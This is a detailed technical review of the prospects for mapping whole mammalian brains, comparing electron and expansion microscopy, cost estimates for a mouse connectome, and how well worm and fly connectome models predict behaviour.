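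This part of the memo is in tension with its account of when emulations might matter. The author thinks emulation has its best chance under a worldwide halt to AI development, which governments would probably agree to only if they had concluded that advanced AI was too dangerous to trust. Those governments could hardly reject emulations on the ground that AI is just as trustworthy. If AI does turn out to be trustworthy, they will have little need for emulations. The comparison with AI is therefore of little use in the case that matters most, where the choice would be between trusting emulations and trusting living people.

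## How soon a whole mammalian brain could be scanned

Emulating a person and mapping a mouse's reward circuits both begin with a scan of dead brain tissue. A mouse brain is about 450 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million, and nobody has yet mapped much more than one cubic millimetre of either down to its synapses. The basic method works at that size, so how soon a whole mouse brain can be mapped depends mostly on how cheaply laboratories can repeat the process hundreds of times without losing tissue or accuracy.

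### From a brain to a wiring diagram

After fixing a brain for electron microscopy, a laboratory stains it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. The stain has to soak in evenly, which is much harder in a mouse brain than in a fly's. In *mEMbrain*, researchers practised on a newborn mouse, whose brain is smaller than an adult's. They stained and cut the whole brain, but for the test they imaged a piece of cortex only 4 micrometres thick.

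Jain and Lichtman's *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) describes two ways of dividing stained tissue into layers. The first is to cut slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and image them one by one. The second is to image the exposed face of a solid block, shave that layer off and image the face beneath. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex cut it into 25,000 slices. A mouse brain is about a centimetre long, so it would yield roughly 250,000 slices of the same thickness.

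A lost slice of tissue leaves a gap in every neuron that passed through it. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) note in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that lost sections in a recent cubic-millimetre sample forced researchers to split the volume and reconstruct the parts separately.

The microscope records the tissue as a grid of tiny blocks called voxels. Schons takes each voxel to be about 10 nanometres on a side. Rounding a mouse brain up to 500 cubic millimetres and allowing one byte per voxel gives

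5 × 10²⁰ nm³ ÷ 10³ nm³ per voxel = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, or 500 petabytes.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows voxels a few tens of nanometres across. Doubling the side of a voxel cuts the data to an eighth, so a tracing program that could work with coarser images would save a lot of money.

After the images are aligned, tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into fragments (a split error). It can also join parts of different neurons (a merge error), which gives one cell connections that belong to another. Proofreading a fruit-fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Schons, and a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, takes 40 hours or more.

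### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer together than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that. Expansion microscopy gets round the limit with a gel much like the absorbent material in nappies. Researchers attach the tissue's proteins to it, and when they add water, both swell evenly in every direction. If the tissue grows by a factor *k* in each direction, the smallest detail the microscope can see in the original tissue is

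d = 200 nm ÷ k

Swelling the tissue fivefold in each dimension gives a resolution of about 40 nanometres, and swelling it twentyfold gives about 10. But the volume grows by the cube of that factor, so a whole mouse brain swollen twentyfold would become about 3.6 litres of gel, which laboratories would have to cut, stain and image without tearing.

Expansion is attractive mainly because researchers can label molecules in the swollen tissue with fluorescent antibodies that bind to chosen proteins. Park and colleagues imaged 23 labels in the same piece of mouse brain, five of them for synaptic proteins, and could tell synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. That information matters for simulating the tissue or working out what a reward circuit does.

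Expansion has a weaker case on speed. The standard plan for a mouse map is Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, which the medical charity published in 2023. As Schons summarises its schedule, 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years. Each would have to image 4.5 to 5 cubic millimetres a year. In a published test of LICONN, an expansion method for tracing all the neurons in a sample, a light microscope took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres. If it never stopped, it would image

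0.001 mm³ × 8,760 hours ÷ 6.5 hours ≈ 1.3 mm³ a year.

That is about a quarter of what Wellcome expects from an electron microscope, but expansion microscopy could still be cheaper. Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains*, puts the price of each fast electron microscope at several million dollars, not including the vibration-free room it needs. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, expects faster light microscopes to match electron microscopes in resolution and speed at a tenth of the cost.

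| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest visible detail | A few nanometres within a slice | About 40 nm with fivefold swelling, 10 nm with twentyfold |
| Output of one microscope | About 5 mm³ a year in Wellcome's plan | About 1.3 mm³ a year, from a small test |
| Molecular detail | Mostly shapes, in grey | Chosen proteins, with up to 23 labels in one sample |
| Cost of equipment | Several million dollars per fast microscope | A tenth as much for the same output, if Payne is right |
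| Mammalian tissue covered | About 1 mm³ | 0.01 mm³ with some neurons labelled, or 0.001 mm³ with all of them |

### What laboratories have mapped so far

| Specimen | Published | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons | About ten years, by hand |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | About 140,000 neurons | 21 million images, 33 person-years of proofreading, over $40 million |
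| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 neurons, 124 million synapses | Seven electron microscopes for a year |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | Unfinished as of early 2026 | About 100,000 neurons | Over $10 million since 2019 |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 2025 | About 1 mm³, 523 million synapses | Seven years, over 150 scientists |
| Human, temporal cortex | 2024 | About 1 mm³ | A collaboration between Google and Harvard |

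Repeating a map can become much faster, as it did with the worm. The first map took a decade, but by 2021 another team had completed eight more in two years, a fortyfold increase in speed by Jain and Lichtman's count.

Mapping the female fly's brain took a much larger organisation. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) credits the 21 million images to Davi Bock's laboratory. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, 287 researchers from more than 76 laboratories, along with members of the public, then spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's errors. Schons's figure of 20 to 30 minutes per neuron gives a similar total of 23 to 35 person-years for the whole brain. Balwit adds that proofreading accounted for about 95% of the project's cost. That would be more than a million dollars per person-year, so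 the share must include a lot of other work, such as building the tools and naming the cells.

In September 2026 an international team published the male fly map in *Cell*. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how the researchers cut the nervous system, which is about the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and imaged each one by scanning its surface and shaving that surface away. Unlike the earlier map, which covered only a brain, this one includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes the brain and cord as fully proofread.

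Comparing male and female fly brains has already been useful. About 95% of the cells are common to both sexes, and the remaining 5% may help explain why males court and females lay eggs. This is encouraging for the comparisons Marblestone and Payne plan in mammals, although the fly researchers could draw on decades of courtship research.

The zebrafish would be the first vertebrate with a complete brain map. Schons reports that researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. They succeeded only after hundreds of attempts. When Schons wrote in early 2026, they were still proofreading the map and expected to finish it that year.

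In the mouse sample, too, researchers recorded activity before they mapped the wiring, filming the animal's neurons while showing it short video clips (Princeton University, 2025). Software traced the whole cubic millimetre, but people had properly checked only a small part of it. According to Park and colleagues, a release of about 1,500 proofread cells from the largest section took more than a million corrections. Those cells make up roughly 1% of the sample's neurons, and each needed nearly 700 corrections on average.

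The human sample is a similar size, about a millionth of a whole brain. *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) announced its publication in *Science*. The sample contains some oddities that nobody had predicted, such as axons tied in knots.

### Why the estimates for a mouse differ so much

Wellcome's estimate for a mouse brain is high because mouse neurons cost much more to proofread than fly neurons. It puts imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion, with the whole project taking up to 17 years. Wellcome's summary puts manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years and sets a goal of a complete map in 10 to 15 years. More recent estimates are far lower.

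| Estimate | Cost | Time | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | $7–21 billion | Up to 17 years | Tens of thousands of people do the checking |
| Payne, 2024 | At least a hundred times less | 5 years | Neurons carry labels that let software correct itself |
| Schons, 2026 | About $100 million | About 5 years | Expansion, labels and better software all work |
| Schons, later in the same essay | Low hundreds of millions for the first map, tens of millions for each later one | Not stated | Software does nearly all the proofreading |
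| Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | About $30 million a brain, averaged over five | First map after two years | One facility maps five brains |

The fly map supports Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years. A mouse brain contains over 10,000 times as much wiring as a fly's, so if the effort grew in proportion, the fly's 33 person-years would become 330,000. Schons also puts the cost of proofreading a single rodent neuron at about $1,000. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, more than three times Wellcome's upper estimate. Those who expect to spend $100 million don't expect people to do the work in the old way.

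The lower estimates are closer to one another than they first appear. Marblestone and Payne's $150 million includes about $50 million of equipment. If all of the equipment is counted toward the first brain, that brain would cost about $70 million and each of the others about $20 million. Schons also estimates that the first map would cost more than later ones. Zanichelli and colleagues list a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more.

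Several of these estimates rest on E11 Bio's hopes for its own technology, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Payne runs E11 Bio and co-wrote the $150 million proposal. Balwit attributes the figure of $100 million and five years to E11 Bio, and Schons cites its method as one of three reasons for the same figure.

A rough budget for judging which of Schons's two figures is easier to defend comes to $300–640 million, including electron imaging at Wellcome's price. Payne's version of Wellcome's budget includes about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them for the first time, which he thinks more efficient programs could cut to $8–80 million. Schons says that PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would lower Wellcome's proofreading cost from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260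 million.

That is close to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. To reach $100 million, imaging would also have to become ten times cheaper, and proofreading would have to cost 100 to 300 times less than Wellcome expected, even if the other software met Payne's most optimistic figure. This is possible if labels and better tracing each remove errors that the other misses, but no one has tried the two together on a large piece of brain.

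Storage could make any of these budgets too low. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. A cheap project would have to process the images as they arrived and discard most of the detail. If the tracing program later turned out to have made a systematic mistake, there might be no original images to recheck.

### Which of the savings have worked

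Expansion has the best-supported chemistry. Researchers first reported it in 2015, and LICONN has since shown that a light microscope can follow the thinnest branches of neurons in a dense block of tissue. But that block was about 0.001 cubic millimetres, and a whole mouse brain is about 450,000 times larger. A method that works on a thin slice may fail on a whole organ if the gel swells unevenly or the antibodies don't reach the middle.

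E11 Bio labels cells with a method it calls PRISM. Researchers inject a mouse with harmless viruses that carry the genes for 18 small protein tags. Each infected neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and makes the corresponding tags throughout its branches. After the mouse dies, the researchers swell the tissue and wash it with antibodies in several rounds to see which tags each piece of neuron contains. The combination of tags serves as the cell's barcode, so if two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron.

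Each tag is either present or absent, so *n* tags provide 2ⁿ barcodes, and 18 provide 262,144. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so many would share a barcode. With 33 tags, there would be about 8.6 billion barcodes. If each neuron got one at random, with every barcode equally likely, a given neuron would have less than a 1% chance of matching any other in the brain. Fewer tags might be enough in practice, because software can also use the shape and position of a fragment. But viruses don't infect cells evenly, which increases the number of tags needed.

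Park and colleagues tested the barcodes in about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. With the barcodes, their software could follow a labelled neuron on average eight times as far before making a mistake as it could with a single fluorescent label. It also rejoined branches across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres. This is impressive for a new method, but the comparison was with other light microscopy, not the best tracing of electron images. The researchers also labelled only a sparse selection of neurons. A connectome requires tracing all of them, and tracing is hardest when the neurons to be traced are packed closely together. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, themselves call the work a pilot study.

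Payne's schedule from December 2024 depends on imaging ten times as much tissue each year. Starting from 0.01 cubic millimetres, a laboratory would need between four and five tenfold increases to reach a whole mouse brain, which fits his five-year target. He expected to publish the pilot early in 2025, but the preprint appeared in late September. Tenfold annual growth from then would reach a whole brain around the middle of 2030. The first increases are the easiest, because a team can run its microscope for longer. The last would require many microscopes and a way of delivering viruses to every part of the brain.

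Google released PATHFINDER in May 2025. It learns from neurons that people have already corrected, and when it considers joining two fragments it estimates whether the result looks like a real neuron. Google's researchers tested it on the axons in one block of mouse cortex, so the 80-fold saving compares its performance on a sample with earlier estimates for a whole brain. Schons also gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that is the rate for one person working with the software, a mouse brain would take

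4.5 × 10¹¹ µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour ≈ 6.7 million hours,

or about 3,350 years of full-time work. Dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by 80 gives only 1,250. Even on the lower figure, the project would keep 250 people busy for five years. That is affordable for a government or a very rich donor, but it is not yet the automatic proofreading that the cheapest estimates assume.

Automation has worked on a complete nervous system only in the fly, where it did a modest share of the job. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that examined a million unattached fragments in the male fly map. It found about 200,000 connections between fragments that the team could accept without human review, which raised the completeness of the wiring by 1.3 percentage points. On larger errors, people working with the program found 90% of the useful corrections with 20% of the usual effort.

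More recently, *ConnectomeBench2* reported a single AI model that was as accurate as people at repairing splits and spotting merges in several species. Its accuracy can fall on tissue unlike its training data, though how much the tissue differs helps predict where. A whole mouse brain contains many regions that no one has mapped, including most of those Byrnes cares about. Proofreaders may therefore have much new work to do in the hypothalamus and brainstem even after software can reliably proofread the cortex.

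### Mouse projects under way in 2026

The main American effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which NIH, the US government's medical research funder, launched in 2023 to develop ways of mapping connections in brains from mice to humans. Schons says it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The director of NIH's BRAIN Initiative wrote in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that mapping a whole mouse brain would take many years, because the brain is about 500 times the size of the piece already mapped.

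Lichtman leads one of the programme's centres at Harvard. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the centre will image ten cubic millimetres with electron microscopes and map the hippocampal formation (which includes the hippocampus and nearby areas). The grant runs from September 2023 to August 2028, and NIH provided about $3.3 million in the 2024 financial year. Five years at that rate would total nearly $17 million, or about $1.7 million per cubic millimetre. A whole brain at that price would cost about $750 million, although much of the current grant pays for developing tools that later projects could reuse.

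The hippocampus is a sensible choice for studying memory, but mapping it does little to advance Byrnes's plan. If safety researchers want the steering circuits mapped early, somebody will have to fund a similar project for those circuits. That project wouldn't have to wait for a whole-brain map, since a laboratory that can image ten cubic millimetres of hippocampus could image other regions with the same machines.

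In 2024, Wellcome awarded a grant to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, which helped produce the male fly map. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a plan to map the structure of complete vertebrate brains, and then mammalian ones. With the Harvard centre and E11 Bio, at least three serious groups are now working towards a whole mouse brain. Harvard's ten-cubic-millimetre volume, due by August 2028, will be the best early test of whether electron microscopy can be scaled up to that size.

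New American money seems to favour smaller projects. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reported that on 31 August NIH invited applications for a programme on brain circuits, worth around $1 million a year, and gave scientists 38 days to apply. Such a grant might help a team of three to six investigators interpret part of a map, but it would not pay for a mouse scan. Bock, whose images made the female fly map possible, has $19 million to make electron microscopy available to other researchers. He plans many small comparative projects and no longer wants to map another giant brain.

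This may be better science than racing to finish one mouse brain. Wellcome also recommended mapping many small pieces of mouse brain alongside a complete one, with activity recordings or molecular labels for each. But this approach leaves fewer of the most experienced people working on the whole brain, which is a drawback if speed matters.

A complete mouse map looks more likely in the mid-2030s than by 2030. Finishing by 2030 would require E11 Bio to keep up its tenfold growth and somebody to find at least $100 million soon. A date in the mid-2030s fits Wellcome's range of 2033 to 2038 and allows for the usual number of setbacks. It would also give BRAIN CONNECTS time to finish its pilot before a government commits to mapping the whole brain. A rich donor could bring the date forward by buying microscopes now, but they would help only if the staining and software were good enough.

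### From a mouse to a human

Schons estimates the cost of a human map by multiplying the mouse figure by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but is nearly 2,700 times as large. Imaging and storage costs depend on volume, so if a mouse map costs $100 million, the first human map might cost closer to $270 billion.

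At the speed of the LICONN test, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take

1.2 million mm³ ÷ 1.3 mm³ a year ≈ 900,000 microscope-years.

Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, are much faster. With optics 56 times faster than those in the test, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, and 1,600 machines could do the work in a decade. A project on the scale of a space programme could possibly run that many.

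No one has yet shown that fast light-sheet microscopes can produce images sharp enough to trace every neuron in greatly swollen tissue, let alone do so continuously for years. LICONN showed that researchers can trace neurons in such tissue, but with slow imaging. Researchers have demonstrated the fast microscopes on large samples, but with less swelling. Imaging a mouse's 450-cubic-millimetre brain in a year would take about 330 of the slower microscopes but only six of the faster ones, so Marblestone and Payne's two-year schedule for a first map more or less depends on the faster ones working in greatly swollen tissue.

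McIntyre hopes to scan a brain within a year for less than $100 million. If he means a human brain, the project would by these figures need 16,000 of the faster microscopes running at once, with less than $6,250 to spend on each, including the staff to run it.

Some of the mouse methods don't transfer easily to people. PRISM relies on living neurons to make the tags, so researchers would have to spread viruses through a living person's whole brain. A volunteer for emulation might agree to this, but the requirement rules out most donated brains. A project could instead use dense staining, as in LICONN, and better tracing software, such as PATHFINDER. A human brain expanded twentyfold in each dimension would fill nearly 10,000 litres, so laboratories would have to cut it up before expanding it, and each cut would add a place where tracing a neuron could fail.

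Storage needs grow in the same way. At 10 nanometres a voxel, a human brain would produce about 1.2 million petabytes of images. Storing them would cost more than $2 trillion at the prices Payne used for the mouse, but a project could avoid most of that cost by compressing the images as it went. Proofreading is harder to avoid. At PATHFINDER's rate, checking a human brain would take about nine million person-years. For 1,000 people to finish in ten years, software would have to cut that work by a further factor of 900.

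## How well a wiring diagram predicts what a brain does

To simulate a brain from its connectome, researchers have to add what the connectome doesn't show, including how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how readily each neuron fires. Most of the evidence on whether they can do this comes from worms and flies, the animals with complete connectomes.

### What the worm's map leaves out

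The obstacle to emulating a worm is choosing the right values for the simulated neurons and their connections, not computing power. Schons estimates that one chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, and *C. elegans* has 302. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength. Researchers usually infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory from the chemical that the first neuron releases, but the same chemical can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors. Most worm neurons also respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes, so modellers can't treat them as simple switches.

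In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on one neuron at a time in the worm's head, filmed the others, and recorded how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. By repeating the test in mutant worms, they showed that some of the difference comes from chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

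Many of these signals are neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that the sending cell doesn't touch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of these signals, based on the worm's anatomy, data on which genes each cell uses, and laboratory tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. The network is dense, and scientists had hardly studied several of its most connected neurons. Researchers can therefore map the signals missing from a wiring diagram, but they need molecular data as well as anatomy. Even then, the map shows only which cells could signal to each other, not when they do.

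A modeller could try to infer the missing values from recordings of a living worm, but the recordings are poor. The best ones capture about half the neurons of an immobilised worm for a few minutes. In a worm that crawls freely, they capture less than a third. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Schons cites these limits in reply to critics who treat the worm as proof that emulation doesn't work. The reply is fair in that modellers have lacked data, but it also implies that the wiring was not enough without recordings.

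The most ambitious worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which a team at Peking University published in December 2024, according to National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. Detailed model neurons control a simulated body, which moves through a simulated environment and senses the result. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. According to a passage from the paper reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the model has 136 neurons, chosen for their role in sensing and movement. Building in the cells' shapes, electrical properties and connections made the model accurate only in its structure, and the network didn't behave realistically until the team had optimised it. The model's synapses are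 fixed, so it cannot learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

Modellers have also had some success modelling only part of the worm. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by more than 100 others that connect to them. The model's parameters come partly from whole-brain recordings, and it reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backing up. In the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the modellers also stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with an experimental map of how signals spread. This is a harder test than matching the crawling, because a model can produce the right movement through the wrong mechanism.

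Modelling the whole worm would take several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals, according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. Nobody has collected such a data set in the forty years since the first map of the worm's wiring.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has given better results, even though its brain is more than 400 times larger. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with the same two equations for each:

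dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input it has recently received. Without new input, *g* fades within a few milliseconds (τ is 5 milliseconds) and the voltage drifts back to rest more slowly (*T* is 20 milliseconds). When another neuron spikes, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for every excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for every inhibitory one. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. By these equations, it takes simultaneous input through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron spike, though weaker inputs add up if they arrive close together.

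The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and software predicted each neuron's chemical messenger from the images. Earlier studies supplied everything else except the model's one free parameter, 0.275. The researchers then made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, and a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

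In the largest test, researchers simulated switching on each of 106 types of neuron and predicted whether the fly's proboscis would lift. They then used light to switch on the same types in living flies.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right 101 times out of 106 (95%). However, most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis, so a program that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 neuron types that do lift the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they could test were correct, or 84% when this screen is excluded.

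Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Someone who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

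Two of the model's failures point to things it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. One type, called Phantom, lifts the proboscis in a real fly, perhaps by inhibiting a second neuron that would otherwise inhibit a third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, affects feeding in ways the model missed. When the researchers disabled a gene only in Usnea that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Its influence may therefore depend on neuropeptides, which also cause errors in worm models.

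The 84% is not a score for the whole brain, because even with the sugar neurons firing at the highest rate, only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons became active. Shiu and colleagues thought the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be right, so most of their tests concern whether a neuron matters to a behaviour, not what it does from moment to moment.

### Training a model to fill in the missing values

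Another approach is to train the model on a task, using machine learning to find the values the scan didn't provide. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, and that all synapses from one type to another have the same strength. This reduced the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734.

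The researchers trained the network to judge how things move in video clips and gave it no recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 copies from different starting points to see how tightly the wiring and the task constrained the result, then compared the copies with findings from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew, for 32 cell types, whether the cell responds to light getting brighter or darker. The combined predictions of the ten copies that did best at the task were correct for all 32. These predictions also identified the two families of neurons that first detect the direction of motion.

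Predicting activity well required both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring and random values, the network predicted most responses to light and dark, but it predicted responses to direction poorly. When the researchers gave a network only the types of cell that connect, without the connections between individual cells, it predicted activity poorly even after training.

Not all the copies worked the way the fly does. In the fly, T4c, one of the motion-detecting cell types, responds to upward motion. Some copies gave it that preference, others made it prefer downward motion, and a third group gave it no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was less than half a per cent below that of the group with the direction reversed. Anyone who judged the copies only by how well they detected motion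 could easily have picked a wrong one. This gives some support to critics who worry that an emulation trained to be useful would drift from the person it copies.

One more measurement in a living fly can settle the matter. When the researchers kept only the copies in which T4c preferred upward motion, those copies were also right about two other cell types that connect to it. A modest number of recordings may therefore improve the predictions a lot, provided they come from the right cells.

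Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when the method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated only a network's connections as known, trained a copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. When a tenth of the possible connections existed, the typical correlation was 0.85. When four-fifths existed, it fell to 0.38, but adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging for using the method on mammals. However, the method also requires somebody to specify the circuit's task, which is easy for motion detection but which nobody could do for most of a human brain.

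### Flies with simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company Shiu joined after his work on the fly model, attracted a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had connected a simulated brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a body in a physics program, and that the fly performed several behaviours. Eon said in its announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, that the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result of the proboscis screen, but Shiu and colleagues reported 91% and 84% for their wider tests.

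Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. The 2024 brain model does not seem to meet even the low standard for an emulation that Shiu helped write for the 2025 survey. In that survey, Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to include different types of cell, but the 2024 model treats every neuron identically. The model also leaves out the nerve cord, through which a fly's brain controls its legs, so another program had to turn the model's output into steps.

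*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a virtual animal's lifelike movement is weak evidence that its brain model is right. Brunton and colleagues connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They linked 148 sensors in the fly's body at random to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues think a random network could have replaced the worm's wiring. They want modellers of virtual animals to connect the right neurons to the right muscles and to make predictions that a laboratory can check.

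A stronger test became possible once researchers had mapped a fly's brain and nerve cord together. Earlier maps left out how the brain interacts with the rest of the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the new map into a network of 172,433 spiking neurons. They kept the values that Shiu and colleagues had used and trained nothing. Two fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body. One converted smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and the other converted the activity of leg neurons into steps.

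The researchers released the virtual fly in nine arenas that contained 32 odour sources behind walls. For comparison, they rewired the network so that every neuron kept the same number of connections but connected to different partners.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learned smells | 11% |
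| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands from a successful run, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This answers much of the sphinx objection, because nobody trained the connection between brain and body, and a random network did badly. The measured wiring clearly contributes something to finding a smell, but this doesn't show that the virtual fly works as a real fly does. The researchers also tested the model without the simulated body, on 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, and set the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed outright. One of these seven involves a neuron that makes a real fly turn towards the side where the neuron is active. The model passed because the neuron increased the signal to the legs on that side, but in the simulated body this makes the fly turn the other way.

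Most of the failures have an identifiable cause. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump reaches its muscle partly through an electrical junction. The map doesn't include that junction, so the signal got through only after the researchers added it by hand. Other pathways needed the constant background activity of a living brain. As a rule of thumb, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses on its target.

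The map also contains at least one important error about whether a neuron excites or inhibits other cells. A large neuron called APL normally inhibits cells in the mushroom body, but in the model it excites them because the software that guesses chemical messengers from images misidentified APL's. A smell activates 5 to 10% of these mushroom body cells in a real fly but 68% in the model, where most of them keep firing after the smell has gone. APL accounts for only a small part of this excess, since silencing the labelled APL cell in the model lowered the share only to 61%. To get a realistic response, Minnick and colleagues had to cut one other class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

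### Whether the real wiring deserves the credit

Most of these studies compare a model that uses the real wiring with one that uses scrambled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, argues that such comparisons can be unfair. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured values until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the scrambled version, even though other values might suit it better.

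The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the two wirings are equally good, but that their scores vary with the unmeasured values. If the modeller keeps only the values that give the real wiring a high score, the real wiring will appear to lead by

σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

where σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is how closely the two wirings' scores rise and fall together, and λ grows as the modeller becomes more selective. With a spread of 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 and only the best fifth of settings kept, λ is 1.4 and the real wiring appears to lead by 0.07, although there is no difference at all.

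Liu then compared wirings in three ways: using parameter values tuned on the real wiring, using the best values for each wiring, and using the best values for each wiring that agree with independent measurements of the fly. In a model of how flies learn smells, the measured wiring from the mushroom body scored 0.09 higher than a scrambled version on the first two tests and 0.09 lower on the third. The result depended on the mix of cell types that respond to a smell. Recordings suggest that one type makes up about 44% of the active cells, and with that mix the model with the real wiring fails to learn. Since flies do learn smells, the model must be missing something.

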